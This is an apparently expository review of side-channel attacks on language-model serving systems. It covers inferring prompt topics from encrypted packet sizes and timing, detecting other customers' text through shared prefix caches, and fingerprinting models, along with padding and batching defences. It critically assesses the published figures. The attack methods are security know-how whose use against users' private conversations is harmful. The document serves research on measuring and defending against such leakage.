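# Benchmarking side-channel attacks on machine-learning serving systems

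## How model serving leaks information and how leakage is measured

A side channel leaks information through how a system runs, such as its timing, message sizes or power use, rather than through its intended output. Attackers have long used side channels to recover cryptographic keys. Services built on machine-learning models leak in the same way, and much recent research looks at large language models, which generate the text in chatbots and coding assistants. Someone who cannot read the traffic between a user and a chatbot may still work out what the user asked about or which model answered. Another customer of the same service may find out that somebody has already sent a particular text.

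To measure such leakage, researchers record what an attacker could record, use it to guess the secret, and count how often they are right. A benchmark fixes the data, conditions and scoring so that different groups can compare their results. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence for encrypted language-model traffic has so far come from separate datasets and settings. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies leakage through a system's functions rather than its execution. For example, an output filter's refusals can reveal what the training data contained.

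### One request, step by step

A user's prompt travels to the service over TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. TLS hides the content of a message but not its size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for modern ciphers as

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

where C is a small constant. Unless the service adds padding, a piece of English text that is seven letters longer makes an encrypted record seven bytes longer. An on-path observer, meaning someone who sees encrypted packets pass between user and service but cannot decrypt or alter them, therefore has the rough length of the prompt before the model has done any work.

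The request reaches the provider's serving engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang that schedules requests and runs a model on them. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the engine works in steps, each with a limited budget of tokens. On the graphics processor that Sun and Xiao (2026) used in *Where the Savings Go*, vLLM's default budget was 2,048 tokens per step. Requests that do not fit wait in a queue and join the batch as room appears, which is called continuous batching. How much a request's performance degrades depends heavily on which other requests share its batch, according to *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025). A co-tenant, another customer whose requests run on the same serving system, can therefore detect other customers' activity from its own waiting times. On an otherwise idle engine, Sun and Xiao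 found that when one request could skip 1,024 tokens of work, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

Computation then has two stages, which Yan and Zhang (2026) set out in *Mirage*. During prefill the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. For an answer of N tokens, the delay that a user experiences is

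$$\text{time to first token} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{gap before token } i.$$

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It mostly reflects queueing and prefill, so it grows with the length of the prompt. The gaps between later tokens mostly reflect decoding and can depend on the text itself. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Carlini and Nasr on techniques that speed up decoding by producing easily predicted tokens faster than hard ones.

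What an on-path observer can learn depends on how the service delivers its answer. When a service returns the complete answer at once, the observer sees the total size and total delay. Chatbots usually stream text as the model generates it, because users dislike waiting several seconds for the first word. Streaming exposes the size of each chunk and the time between chunks. A provider can obscure this pattern by sending several tokens together, but the sizes and timing of the larger chunks remain visible.

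### The prefix cache

Many requests begin with the same text. A company's assistant may put the same long instructions before every question, and each turn of a conversation repeats the earlier turns. During prefill, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prompts with the same opening produce the same keys and values for that opening. A serving engine can store them in a KV cache and reuse them. A KV cache that is reused across requests is called a prefix cache.

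A request is a cache hit if the engine has already computed and stored the results for its opening text, and a cache miss otherwise. A hit is faster because the engine has less prefill to do. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching reduces time to first token by up to 80%.

vLLM reuses cached prompt prefixes only in full blocks of tokens. Its *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation gives an example with four-token blocks, in which a new 14-token prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one. Only eight of them count as a hit, because the third block matches only halfway. vLLM's real blocks hold 16 tokens, so a single timing can reveal whether a block matched, but not how much of it matched. The engine discards the least recently used blocks when it needs memory, and Sun and Xiao found providers describing retention times from about five minutes to 24 hours.

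Whether a co-tenant can exploit a prompt cache depends on who shares it. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish per-user, per-organisation and global caches. They found global caches, which all customers share, at seven of the 17 providers they audited in September and October 2024, and at least five providers changed their practice after hearing of the results. OpenAI now states that it does not share prompt caches between organisations. vLLM offers cache salting, which adds a secret value per account to the cache keys so that accounts cannot reuse each other's entries.

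### Four observers

The stages above leak to different people, and a result obtained for one of them says little about the others.

| Observer | Can record | Tries to infer |
|---|---|---|
| On-path observer | Times, sizes and directions of encrypted packets | Prompt topic, parts of the text, model identity |
| Co-tenant with ordinary API access | Timing and content of answers to its own requests, plus usage and billing data | Another customer's text |
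| Program on the same machine | Activity of shared hardware, such as the processor's caches | Generated text, model architecture |
| Person with physical access | Power consumption, electromagnetic signals | Model weights and architecture, inputs |

McDonald and Bar Or consider on-path observers such as internet providers, government agencies and people on the same café Wi-Fi. These observers only listen, but studies still make some assumptions in their favour. Pouryousef and colleagues, for example, assume that the observer can tell exactly where one interaction ends and the next begins, which may be hard on a busy connection.

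The attacker is a co-tenant who sends requests and times the responses. Yan and Zhang assume this attacker has several accounts and some knowledge of common prompt templates, but cannot see the server or other customers' prompts. In the basic attack, the attacker uses response times to infer whether a candidate text is in the cache. Recovering an unknown text is much harder because it takes many such tests while the victim's blocks are still in memory. Papers on shared caches sometimes measure detection of a candidate text and sometimes recovery of an unknown one.

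A program on the same machine as the model has closer access to the computation. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the output of a locally running model from traces of the processor's cache, a small hardware memory unrelated to the prefix cache. *SparSEEty* (2026) examines how to extract tokens from serving systems that exploit sparsity, meaning they save work by skipping inactive parts of the model. Customers of a remote service normally lack this access, though other software on a user's own laptop may have it.

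Debenedetti and colleagues list earlier experiments that used physical access to recover a model's weights or architecture from electromagnetic signals or power consumption, and one that reconstructed the model's inputs through power analysis. Research on API timing usually excludes hardware leakage by design. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024), for example, examines the software caches of serving systems but excludes leakage through the internal design of graphics processors. Tests with this scope can't show whether a defence prevents leakage to another workload on the same chip.

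### The parts of a measurement

Every measurement needs a target, an observer and some recordings whose true answer the researchers know. Pouryousef and colleagues provide a convenient example. In one experiment their target is the type of prompt, with six possibilities that include summarisation, code generation and mathematical reasoning. Their observer is on the path. The recordings are traces, where a trace is the recorded times, sizes and directions of the packets of one interaction, or an equivalent hardware recording. They write it as

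$$F = \{(t_i, s_i, d_i)\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

with a time, a size and a direction for each of n packets. The labels come free, since the researchers sent the prompts themselves.

They then train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled traces to assign a new trace to one of several known classes. This task is called fingerprinting. The guessing baseline is the accuracy an attacker would get without looking at the trace, which is 16.67% for the six classes here. When the same researchers try to identify which of ten models produced a trace, the baseline is 10%.

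The classifier must be tested on traces it has not seen, which may come either from prompts used in training or from new prompts. Pouryousef and colleagues wrote 60 prompts and sent each one to every model 100 times. They used a prompt-grouped split, which keeps all repetitions of a prompt on the same side, so the test prompts were new to the classifier. In each of five rounds, they trained it on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12. If they had instead set aside a random fifth of the traces, the training data would have contained dozens of traces from the same prompt as nearly every test trace. The classifier could then have recognised the usual answer to "Implement binary search in Python" without learning anything about code generation in general.

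Their test is also closed-world, meaning that every trace belongs to a known class. Real traffic is mostly open-world, with most traces belonging to none of the classes the attacker cares about. McDonald and Bar Or come closer to these conditions by looking for one topic, the legality of money laundering, among unrelated questions from Quora. They reserve 20 of their 100 phrasings of the target question for testing.

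Some studies use a statistical test instead of a classifier. Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times from requests designed to hit a provider's cache and 250 from requests that had to miss. They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They counted a cache as detected only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million trials, and used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests. The test can detect a difference in timing, but it does not measure how often an attacker with one measurement would be right. A negative result also does not prove that there is no cache. DeepSeek's service reported cached tokens in its responses, yet Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in its timings.

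Measured leakage depends on the server's load, so a single result from a quiet server doesn't show how much a busy one would leak. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) timed cache hits and misses on a live vLLM server and expressed the gap as an effect size, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the timings. The effect size averaged 0.78 with only the server's normal users present, and fell to 0.21 when two programs also sent background requests. On a second setup with two machines, it fell from 3.42 to 0.51. The figures without background requests differ more than fourfold between the setups, though the conditions were not fully equivalent.

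### Balanced accuracy, and two papers at 95%

Plain accuracy is the share of all test traces that a classifier gets right. It flatters a classifier when one class is much larger than the rest. Balanced accuracy is the average, over classes, of the share of each class that is identified correctly. For C classes,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i + FN_i},$$

where TP<sub>i</sub> counts the traces of class i that the classifier labels correctly and FN<sub>i</sub> those it misses.

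Suppose a test contains 1,000 traces from three models:

| Model | Traces | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| B | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| C | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Plain accuracy is 877 out of 1,000, or 87.7%. Balanced accuracy is (99% + 50% + 20%) / 3, or 56.3%. Always answering "model A" would give a plain accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of only 33.3%, the guessing baseline for three classes.

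For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is in a cache, many researchers report the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. An advantage of 0 is no better than random guessing, and 1 means the attacker is always right. Balanced accuracy on these questions is (1 + advantage) / 2. When the attacker tries to recover a secret by testing candidates one after another, the natural measure is the attack success rate within N queries, which is the share of secrets recovered when the attacker may test at most N candidates.

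Suppose two papers each report an attack with 95% accuracy. In the first, an on-path observer identifies which of ten models produced a trace. Each model supplies the same number of traces, so guessing would be 10% accurate. The attack has therefore found a real signal, though some of it may disappear on new prompts because the same prompts occur in training and test. In the second, a co-tenant decides whether a text is in the prefix cache, and 50 of the 1,000 test requests are hits. Always answering "miss" would also be 95% accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 50% and an advantage of 0, so this attack may have found no signal.

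Using equal numbers of hits and misses would fix the cache paper's test, but the result still wouldn't show how often the attack's alarms would be correct in practice. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that belongs to the class the attacker is looking for. Suppose the attack correctly identifies 95% of hits and 95% of misses, an advantage of 0.90. If one candidate text in 10,000 is really in the cache, a million tests contain 100 hits. The attacker finds 95 of them but also raises 49,995 false alarms, so about one alarm in 527 is correct.

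McDonald and Bar Or estimate how their classifiers would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. These estimates are projections, because their collected data had close to an even mix, with up to 10,000 target traces and 11,716 unrelated ones per model. That is too few unrelated traces to establish a false-alarm rate well below one in 10,000.

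## Measurements on commercial chat services

An early attack on chatbot traffic needed only token lengths. Several vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, streamed answers in such small pieces that an observer could infer these lengths from packet sizes. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to translate a sequence of lengths into likely sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

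Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used packet timing. A provider can speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so predictable text arrives faster than unpredictable text. Carlini and Nasr couldn't see which techniques OpenAI used, but they measured the effect from outside. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the same time on easy and hard requests, while GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, was twice as fast on the easy ones.

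With GPT-3.5, an attacker could use timing alone to tell with 94.7% accuracy whether a user had asked for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. Broader distinctions were harder to make. On the ChatGPT website, an attacker who also used packet sizes could tell medical from programming questions 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, compared with about 50% for guessing. The attacker identified the correct language out of ten about half the time.

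In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested speculative decoding on their own vLLM server, with a client more than 1,500 miles away. The user asked one of 50 medical questions, all of which the attacker had recorded in advance. Using packet sizes, the attacker identified the question 77.6% of the time when the model's answers varied little and 24.0% when they varied a lot, compared with 2% for guessing. Using the time between packets, the attacker succeeded only 14.4% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. The attack was much less accurate when the researchers reworded the test questions. In experiments with three other kinds of speculative decoding, their best results on reworded questions were 18.8%, 20% and 40%.

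Providers have since changed their traffic. By late 2025, OpenAI's API put a varying number of tokens in each packet, and *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) reports that this defeats the original token-length attack. Recent studies therefore look for patterns across a whole answer, which can remain detectable even when individual token lengths cannot be recovered.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), McDonald and Bar Or tested this approach on 28 models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, DeepSeek and others. Some, such as GPT-4o mini, appear twice because two companies host them.

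The observer tries to distinguish a question about money laundering from unrelated Quora questions. A language model wrote 100 versions of the target question. The researchers sent each version to every model 100 times and each of the 11,716 Quora questions once. They shuffled the two sets together and added stray spaces to make every request unique, so that caching would not distort the timings. Then they trained three kinds of classifier on packet sizes, times or both. They repeated this five times per model, choosing new test versions each time, and reported the median score.

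Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations that raise an alarm. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The study's main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that guesses at random would score about 46%, the share of target traces in the data.

The table shows eight of the 28 models. The precision columns are projections for a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic.

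| Model and host | Area under curve | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall | Tokens per packet (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% | 4.4 |
| o1-mini, OpenAI | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Groq | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
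| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 55.3 |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.2 |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 models exceeded 98% on the main score, but their results list 13 at 98.0% or above and 17 above 97%. The leak was widespread by either count, and most of it came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100.0% on sizes alone and 64.3% on times alone. Scores also varied by host, with GPT-4o mini scoring 98.6% at OpenAI and 93.4% on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

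Randomness in the answers mattered less for McDonald and Bar Or than it had for Wei and colleagues. With GPT-4o on Azure, they found no statistically significant difference between low and high randomness settings, probably because they were trying to identify a topic rather than one exact question, so their classifier didn't depend on getting the same answer each time.

The unrelated questions probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. A random sample of Quora questions is likely to include few about legality, so a classifier could do well by recognising the usual shape of answers to legal questions. Adding questions about tax evasion or bribery would test whether the classifier can recognise money laundering specifically.

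### How many alarms would be correct

The most striking claim in *Whisper Leak* is that, for 17 of the 28 models, an observer could find 5 to 20% of target conversations with 100% precision, even at 10,000 unrelated conversations per target. Their projection from the test set amounts to

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000 f},$$

where r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of unrelated conversations that set off the alarm. If a classifier raises no false alarms in the test, f is zero and the projected precision is 100% at any ratio.

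That zero is stronger evidence if the test included many unrelated conversations. Each round held back 2,000 target traces, from 20 versions of the question sent 100 times each. McDonald and Bar Or do not give the number of unrelated traces, and their description of the split assigns all of these to training and validation. Their results suggest that the test included about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of 11,716. Four models have exactly the same projected precision at 50% recall, 10.5%, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm among 2,343 conversations. One false alarm also gives 2.3% precision at 10% recall, and four models have that figure too. One of them is Claude 3 Haiku, whose projected precision falls from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10% recall, probably because of a single conversation.

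The false-alarm rate can be above zero even if a test produces no false alarms. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent conversations is about e<sup>−nf</sup>, which drops to 5% when nf is about 3. The upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 11,716 conversations, the limit is 0.026%, or 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations. If there is one real target among those conversations and recall is 5 to 20%, the observer finds an average of only 0.05 to 0.2 targets for up to 2.6 false alarms.

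| Unrelated conversations tested, no false alarms | Highest compatible false-alarm rate | Lowest compatible precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,343 (probable test set) | 0.128% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 11,716 (all that were collected per model) | 0.026% | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| 109,000 | 0.0028% | 15% | 42% |
| 1,350,000 | 0.00022% | 69% | 90% |

Precision could be as low as about 2 to 7% even if the test had included every unrelated conversation, and as low as about 0.4 to 1.5% with the test set the researchers probably used. The real precision may be far higher, but showing 90% precision at 20% recall would have required about 1.35 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

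The third row matches McDonald and Bar Or's larger collection for GPT-4o on Azure, which has 121,111 conversations, roughly 109,000 of them unrelated. They used it to show that the attack improves with more training data, which suggests a well-funded observer could do better than their main results. An observer could also watch the same person over many conversations and act only on repeated alarms.

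McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading of their projections. Microsoft gives a similar warning in its account of the research, but also says that a government agency or internet provider could reliably identify people asking about sensitive topics. Although the experiment shows that the topic leaks, it doesn't establish reliable identification when only one conversation in 10,000 is on that topic.

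### Padding, batching and injected packets

A provider can disguise the traffic in several ways. Padding adds meaningless bytes to each packet to hide the length of the text. Token batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes in dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and hard to protect.

| Defence | Host | Score without defence | Score with defence | Main cost |
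|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Packet injection | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The researchers tested padding on real traffic collected with and without the defence, but simulated batching and injection by editing recorded traces. Batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried, and they concluded that five tokens per packet would remove most of the risk. Yet Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and were still among the most exposed. Injection also had uneven results. When the attack used only packet sizes, injection lowered the score for xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

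Microsoft considers the padded Azure traffic no longer a practical risk, although the classifier still scored 92.9% on it. That score alone isn't enough to judge the practical risk, because the test had nearly as many target conversations as unrelated ones, and McDonald and Bar Or give no projected precision for padded traffic. The baseline also changed between collections. In their main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on unpadded traffic from GPT-4o mini at Azure, 6.2 points below the unpadded score in the table. That gap is larger than the effect of padding, so collecting padded and unpadded traffic in parallel was essential to measuring that effect.

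Wei and colleagues found that padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced their attack to random guessing but multiplied the amount of text data by 230. Random padding of up to 48 bytes multiplied it by five to eight. With this padding, the attack's accuracy fell close to chance on two of their three local systems. On the third, which drafts its tokens from a store of past conversations, accuracy fell only from 100% to 27%. Sending the output of 20 generation steps together reduced accuracy on that system to 52%.

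The factor of 230 overstates how much padding would enlarge packets on a real connection, because it leaves out the formatting around each token. Carlini and Nasr found that Claude 3 Opus wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting. With that included, padding to 1,024 bytes would make a packet about eight times larger.

Providers have mostly chosen random padding as a defense. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies' applications, added it in March 2024 in response to the work of Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Microsoft and Mistral adopted similar measures. Other providers declined to act or never replied. All the main results in *Whisper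 Leak* predate these fixes, so they do not measure the protected services.

### NetEcho and the recovery of whole conversations

Zhang and colleagues claim that deployed defences fail. In October 2025 they described seven common ways of deploying a language model, which differ in who runs the model, who runs the user interface and which defences apply. They attacked six, leaving out the vendors' own chat interfaces, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which combine batching with padding. Their experiments therefore did not test the most thorough deployed defence.

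Some of the other failures occur where traffic isn't padded. For example, if a company builds a medical chatbot on a provider's padded API, the provider pads its traffic to the company's server, but the server unpacks the text and often streams it to the user one token at a time. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi can then see unpadded traffic. This problem may be common, since Zhang and colleagues found that popular software for building chat interfaces doesn't support padding. It is a good reason to test the whole application and not only the API, but it doesn't show that padding fails where a provider uses it. Zhang and colleagues also had to simulate the padded services on their own vLLM servers, because few vendors offered them.

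They first tried to identify the topic of a conversation from ten medical or ten legal categories. Using the number of tokens in each group and their length in characters, they were right 73.0 to 98.2% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Padding hides the lengths but may leave the token counts visible, and by their account it reduces the attack to what the counts alone reveal. The protection then depends heavily on the service:

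| Service | Medical topics: counts and lengths | Medical topics: counts only | Legal topics: counts and lengths | Legal topics: counts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 98.2% | 73.3% | 92.9% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o API | 73.0% | 11.0% | 80.7% | 10.1% |

DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once, so the number it accepts at each step depends on the text and remains visible. GPT-4o's API nearly always sent two tokens together, so the counts revealed almost nothing.

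Dummy packets had little effect until they made up a large part of the traffic. Adding 20% more packets lowered attack accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. Adding 100% more lowered accuracy on the GPT-based chatbot to between 32% and 39%. Individual results were erratic, though. In one case, accuracy rose from 68.8% with 1% dummy packets to 94.0% with 5%.

The study reports an average success rate of 95% for recovering the text of both the prompt and the response. The attacker first sends thousands of similar questions to the same application and records the traffic. When the attacker captures a victim's traffic, software finds the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic, and language models use them to write a likely prompt and response. Zhang and colleagues compared these with the originals by characters, shared words and meaning. They averaged the scores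 for prompt and response and counted an average of 50% or more as a success. They drew 100 test conversations for each experiment.

A 50% threshold is easy to reach when the conversations are already alike. The medical prompts all followed the same structured form. Before the language models wrote anything, the recorded prompts that the search returned had an average similarity to the victim's of 60% by characters, 85% by words and 94% by meaning. With the three measures weighted equally, prompts and responses together averaged about 69% for the medical data and 52% for the legal data, so the typical search result would have passed the threshold. The paper gives no success rate for the search results alone, so the 95% doesn't show how much the reconstruction added.

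The similarity scores are more informative. For medical responses from the GPT-based chatbot, character-level similarity rose from 32% to 85%, which is strong evidence that the traffic revealed actual wording. With the GPT-4o API, it reached only 47%, and the recovered medical prompts were no closer in meaning to the originals than those the search had already found.

NetEcho's 95% for text recovery isn't comparable with its 73% for identifying medical topics through the GPT-4o API. Topic identification has one right answer and a known guessing rate of 10%, while text recovery only has to pass a threshold, which a similar but different conversation can do. The 95% also isn't comparable with the 29% of responses that Weiss and colleagues reconstructed, although Zhang and colleagues took their threshold from that work. NetEcho's figure averages prompts with responses, and its attacker has thousands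 of examples from the same narrow field.

### Prompt caches shared between customers

Gu and colleagues measured a leak that other customers of a service can exploit. The null hypothesis in their audit is that a provider doesn't cache prompts, in which case response times for intended cache hits and misses should have the same distribution. They collected both kinds of timing in random order.

They first tested a single account. If they detected caching, they tested two users in the same organisation, where the provider supported this, and then two unrelated users. Eight of the 17 providers showed signs of caching, and seven of those eight had global caches. The last column gives the average precision for distinguishing intended cache hits from misses; guessing would score about 0.5.

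| Provider | Model | Widest sharing found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.80 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.84 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.77–0.79 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.70–0.71 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.78–0.79 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.90 |
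| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 0.84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 0.79–0.86 |

The global cache at OpenAI and Azure belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models each shared a cache only within an organisation. This matches both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the test works. OpenAI fixed the embedding model's cache before the paper came out.

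The average precision may understate how easily a real cache hit can be distinguished from a miss. A provider can spread requests over several servers, each with its own cache, so some requests that should have been hits were probably misses. However, the main tests used prompts of several thousand tokens with long matching openings, and accuracy fell towards chance when the prompts or matches were shorter.

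The audit detected only known text. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time but couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the attacker's own request puts the guessed text into the cache. Attacks on prefix caches have gone further in the laboratory, where researchers control the server conditions.

### When a provider changes its system

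Field measurements show that commercial services exposed their users to side-channel attacks on real networks and under the settings providers had chosen. They also showed that seven companies shared caches between unrelated users, which tests on a laboratory server could not have revealed.

These measurements are much weaker evidence about the causes of leakage. GPT-4o mini leaked less on Azure than on OpenAI's own service, but an outsider can't tell whether the reason was batching, network equipment or the way each company ran the model. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that Google, Anthropic and Alibaba batch tokens for efficiency or a smoother interface, and that any privacy benefit is a side effect. If so, a routine update could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

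An update can also make an attack stop working. Carlini and Nasr trained their classifiers on one day's traffic and retested them for a month. Accuracy stayed high for two Claude models and declined slowly for GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-3.5, it stayed high for most of the month and then suddenly fell to chance. Carlini and Nasr think OpenAI changed how it served the model, but they could not check. Someone who first tried the old classifier at the end of that month might have concluded that the attack never worked.

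Gu and colleagues released their code and data, and Microsoft published the collection software for *Whisper Leak*. Others can repeat both procedures, but some providers have since made fixes, so new measurements there would be of a different system. Recorded traffic doesn't change, so researchers can compare new classifiers on a fixed collection, such as the benchmark that Pouryousef and colleagues built from encrypted traffic.

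## A public traffic dataset for identifying models and prompt types

Researchers who study encrypted language-model traffic have mostly recorded their own data. McDonald and Bar Or looked for one topic among unrelated questions, while *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) examined the traffic of AI agents. Pouryousef and colleagues argue that such studies differ so much in their data, collection methods, labels and assumptions about the attacker that nobody can compare the attacks or the defences.

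A dataset published in September 2026 uses one collection procedure and one kind of observer. It contains 60,000 user-model interactions and recordings of AI agents working in teams. Each user interaction is labeled with its model and prompt type, so researchers can test both kinds of fingerprinting on the same traces.

### Earlier work on identifying models

An attacker who can query an application may be able to identify its model from the answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese) does this by sending a few chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. With eight interactions, it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. The method requires reading the replies, so it doesn't exploit a side channel, and an on-path observer could not use it.

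The 95% figure also applies only to that task. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tests LLMmap on a harder task, identifying the parent model from which another model was derived. LLMmap's first choice was correct in 5 of 22 cases, and its top three choices included the parent in 11.

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) identifies models from traffic alone. The method was intended for defensive use, so that a customer could check whether a company that claims to run its own model is secretly forwarding requests to a commercial provider.

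Alhazbi and colleagues first measured the gaps between tokens for 16 small models on one computer. On its GPU, the average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 9.9 milliseconds for a Gemma model with nine billion. On its CPU, the gaps were roughly ten times longer. Timing therefore identifies a model running on particular hardware. They argue that a provider's hardware rarely changes and that an observer can collect new reference traces when it does.

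When they put the client in Sweden and the server in Qatar, the timings of different models overlapped heavily. To handle such noise, they calculated 36 features from packet times and sizes and trained a neural network on them. They then recorded the traffic of ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and tested the network on traffic from a different day, a different location and a VPN connection. They report that accuracy stayed high in these conditions, none of which Pouryousef and colleagues tested.

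### The observer and the recordings

Pouryousef and colleagues assume a closed-world attacker who has labelled traces for every candidate model and prompt type but cannot see IP addresses. Real on-path observers can see these addresses, which often reveal the provider, so they need to distinguish only among that provider's models. Hiding addresses is more realistic when a user reaches many models through one gateway or reseller.

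The dataset uses 60 prompts, ten each for summarisation, code generation, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning, technical explanation and adversarial requests. The researchers opened a new session for each of the 100 repetitions on each of the ten models.

The researchers ran the ten models on their own server, which has two Nvidia H100 graphics processors, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. The models are openly available, have about 3 to 15 billion parameters and include several from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. A commercial provider spreads requests over many machines, batches them with other customers' requests and may pad its answers, and any of these could change the traffic.

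The recording software ran continuously on the network interface facing the client. Another program logged when each interaction started and ended, and the researchers used these times to split the recording into separate traces. They measured packet times from the first packet of each trace, labelled each packet as outgoing or incoming, and removed exact duplicates created when two recording processes captured the same traffic. If a recording contained no packets because of a software fault, they repeated the interaction.

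Two features of this set-up probably help the attacker. The researchers recorded packets at the earliest point where an observer could see them, so the timings contain less network noise than an internet provider would find further along the route. Their server also sent each piece of text in its own message as soon as the model produced it. Several commercial services now use grouping and padding, which would obscure that pattern.

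### Identifying the model

Pouryousef and colleagues calculated 176 numerical features from each trace, such as the average gap between packets or the number of bytes per second. They dropped eight that never varied, which left 168. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

The most useful features described the number, size, duration and spacing of bursts, which are unbroken runs of data-carrying packets in one direction. Suppose a client sends 300 bytes, the server answers with packets of 200, 150 and 400 bytes, the client sends 50 bytes, and the server sends 120. These six packets form four bursts, and the first burst from the server contains 750 bytes. A burst from the server ends only when the client sends data, so the burst pattern depends partly on the client's software.

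The researchers tested each family of features alone and then tested all the others without it. Guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Feature family | Number of features | Accuracy with this family alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 168 | 95.67% | – |
| Bursts | 75 | 94.17% | 86.33% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.83% | 95.83% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.50% | 95.67% |
| Packet order | 22 | 48.00% | 95.83% |
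| Rate | 12 | 47.83% | 97.33% |
| Total volume and direction | 10 | 30.17% | 96.33% |

Burst features alone did almost as well as the full set, and bursts were the only family whose removal lowered accuracy. The other families largely repeat information that the classifier can get elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that comparing single families isn't entirely fair, because there are 75 burst features and only 10 to 28 in each of the other families.

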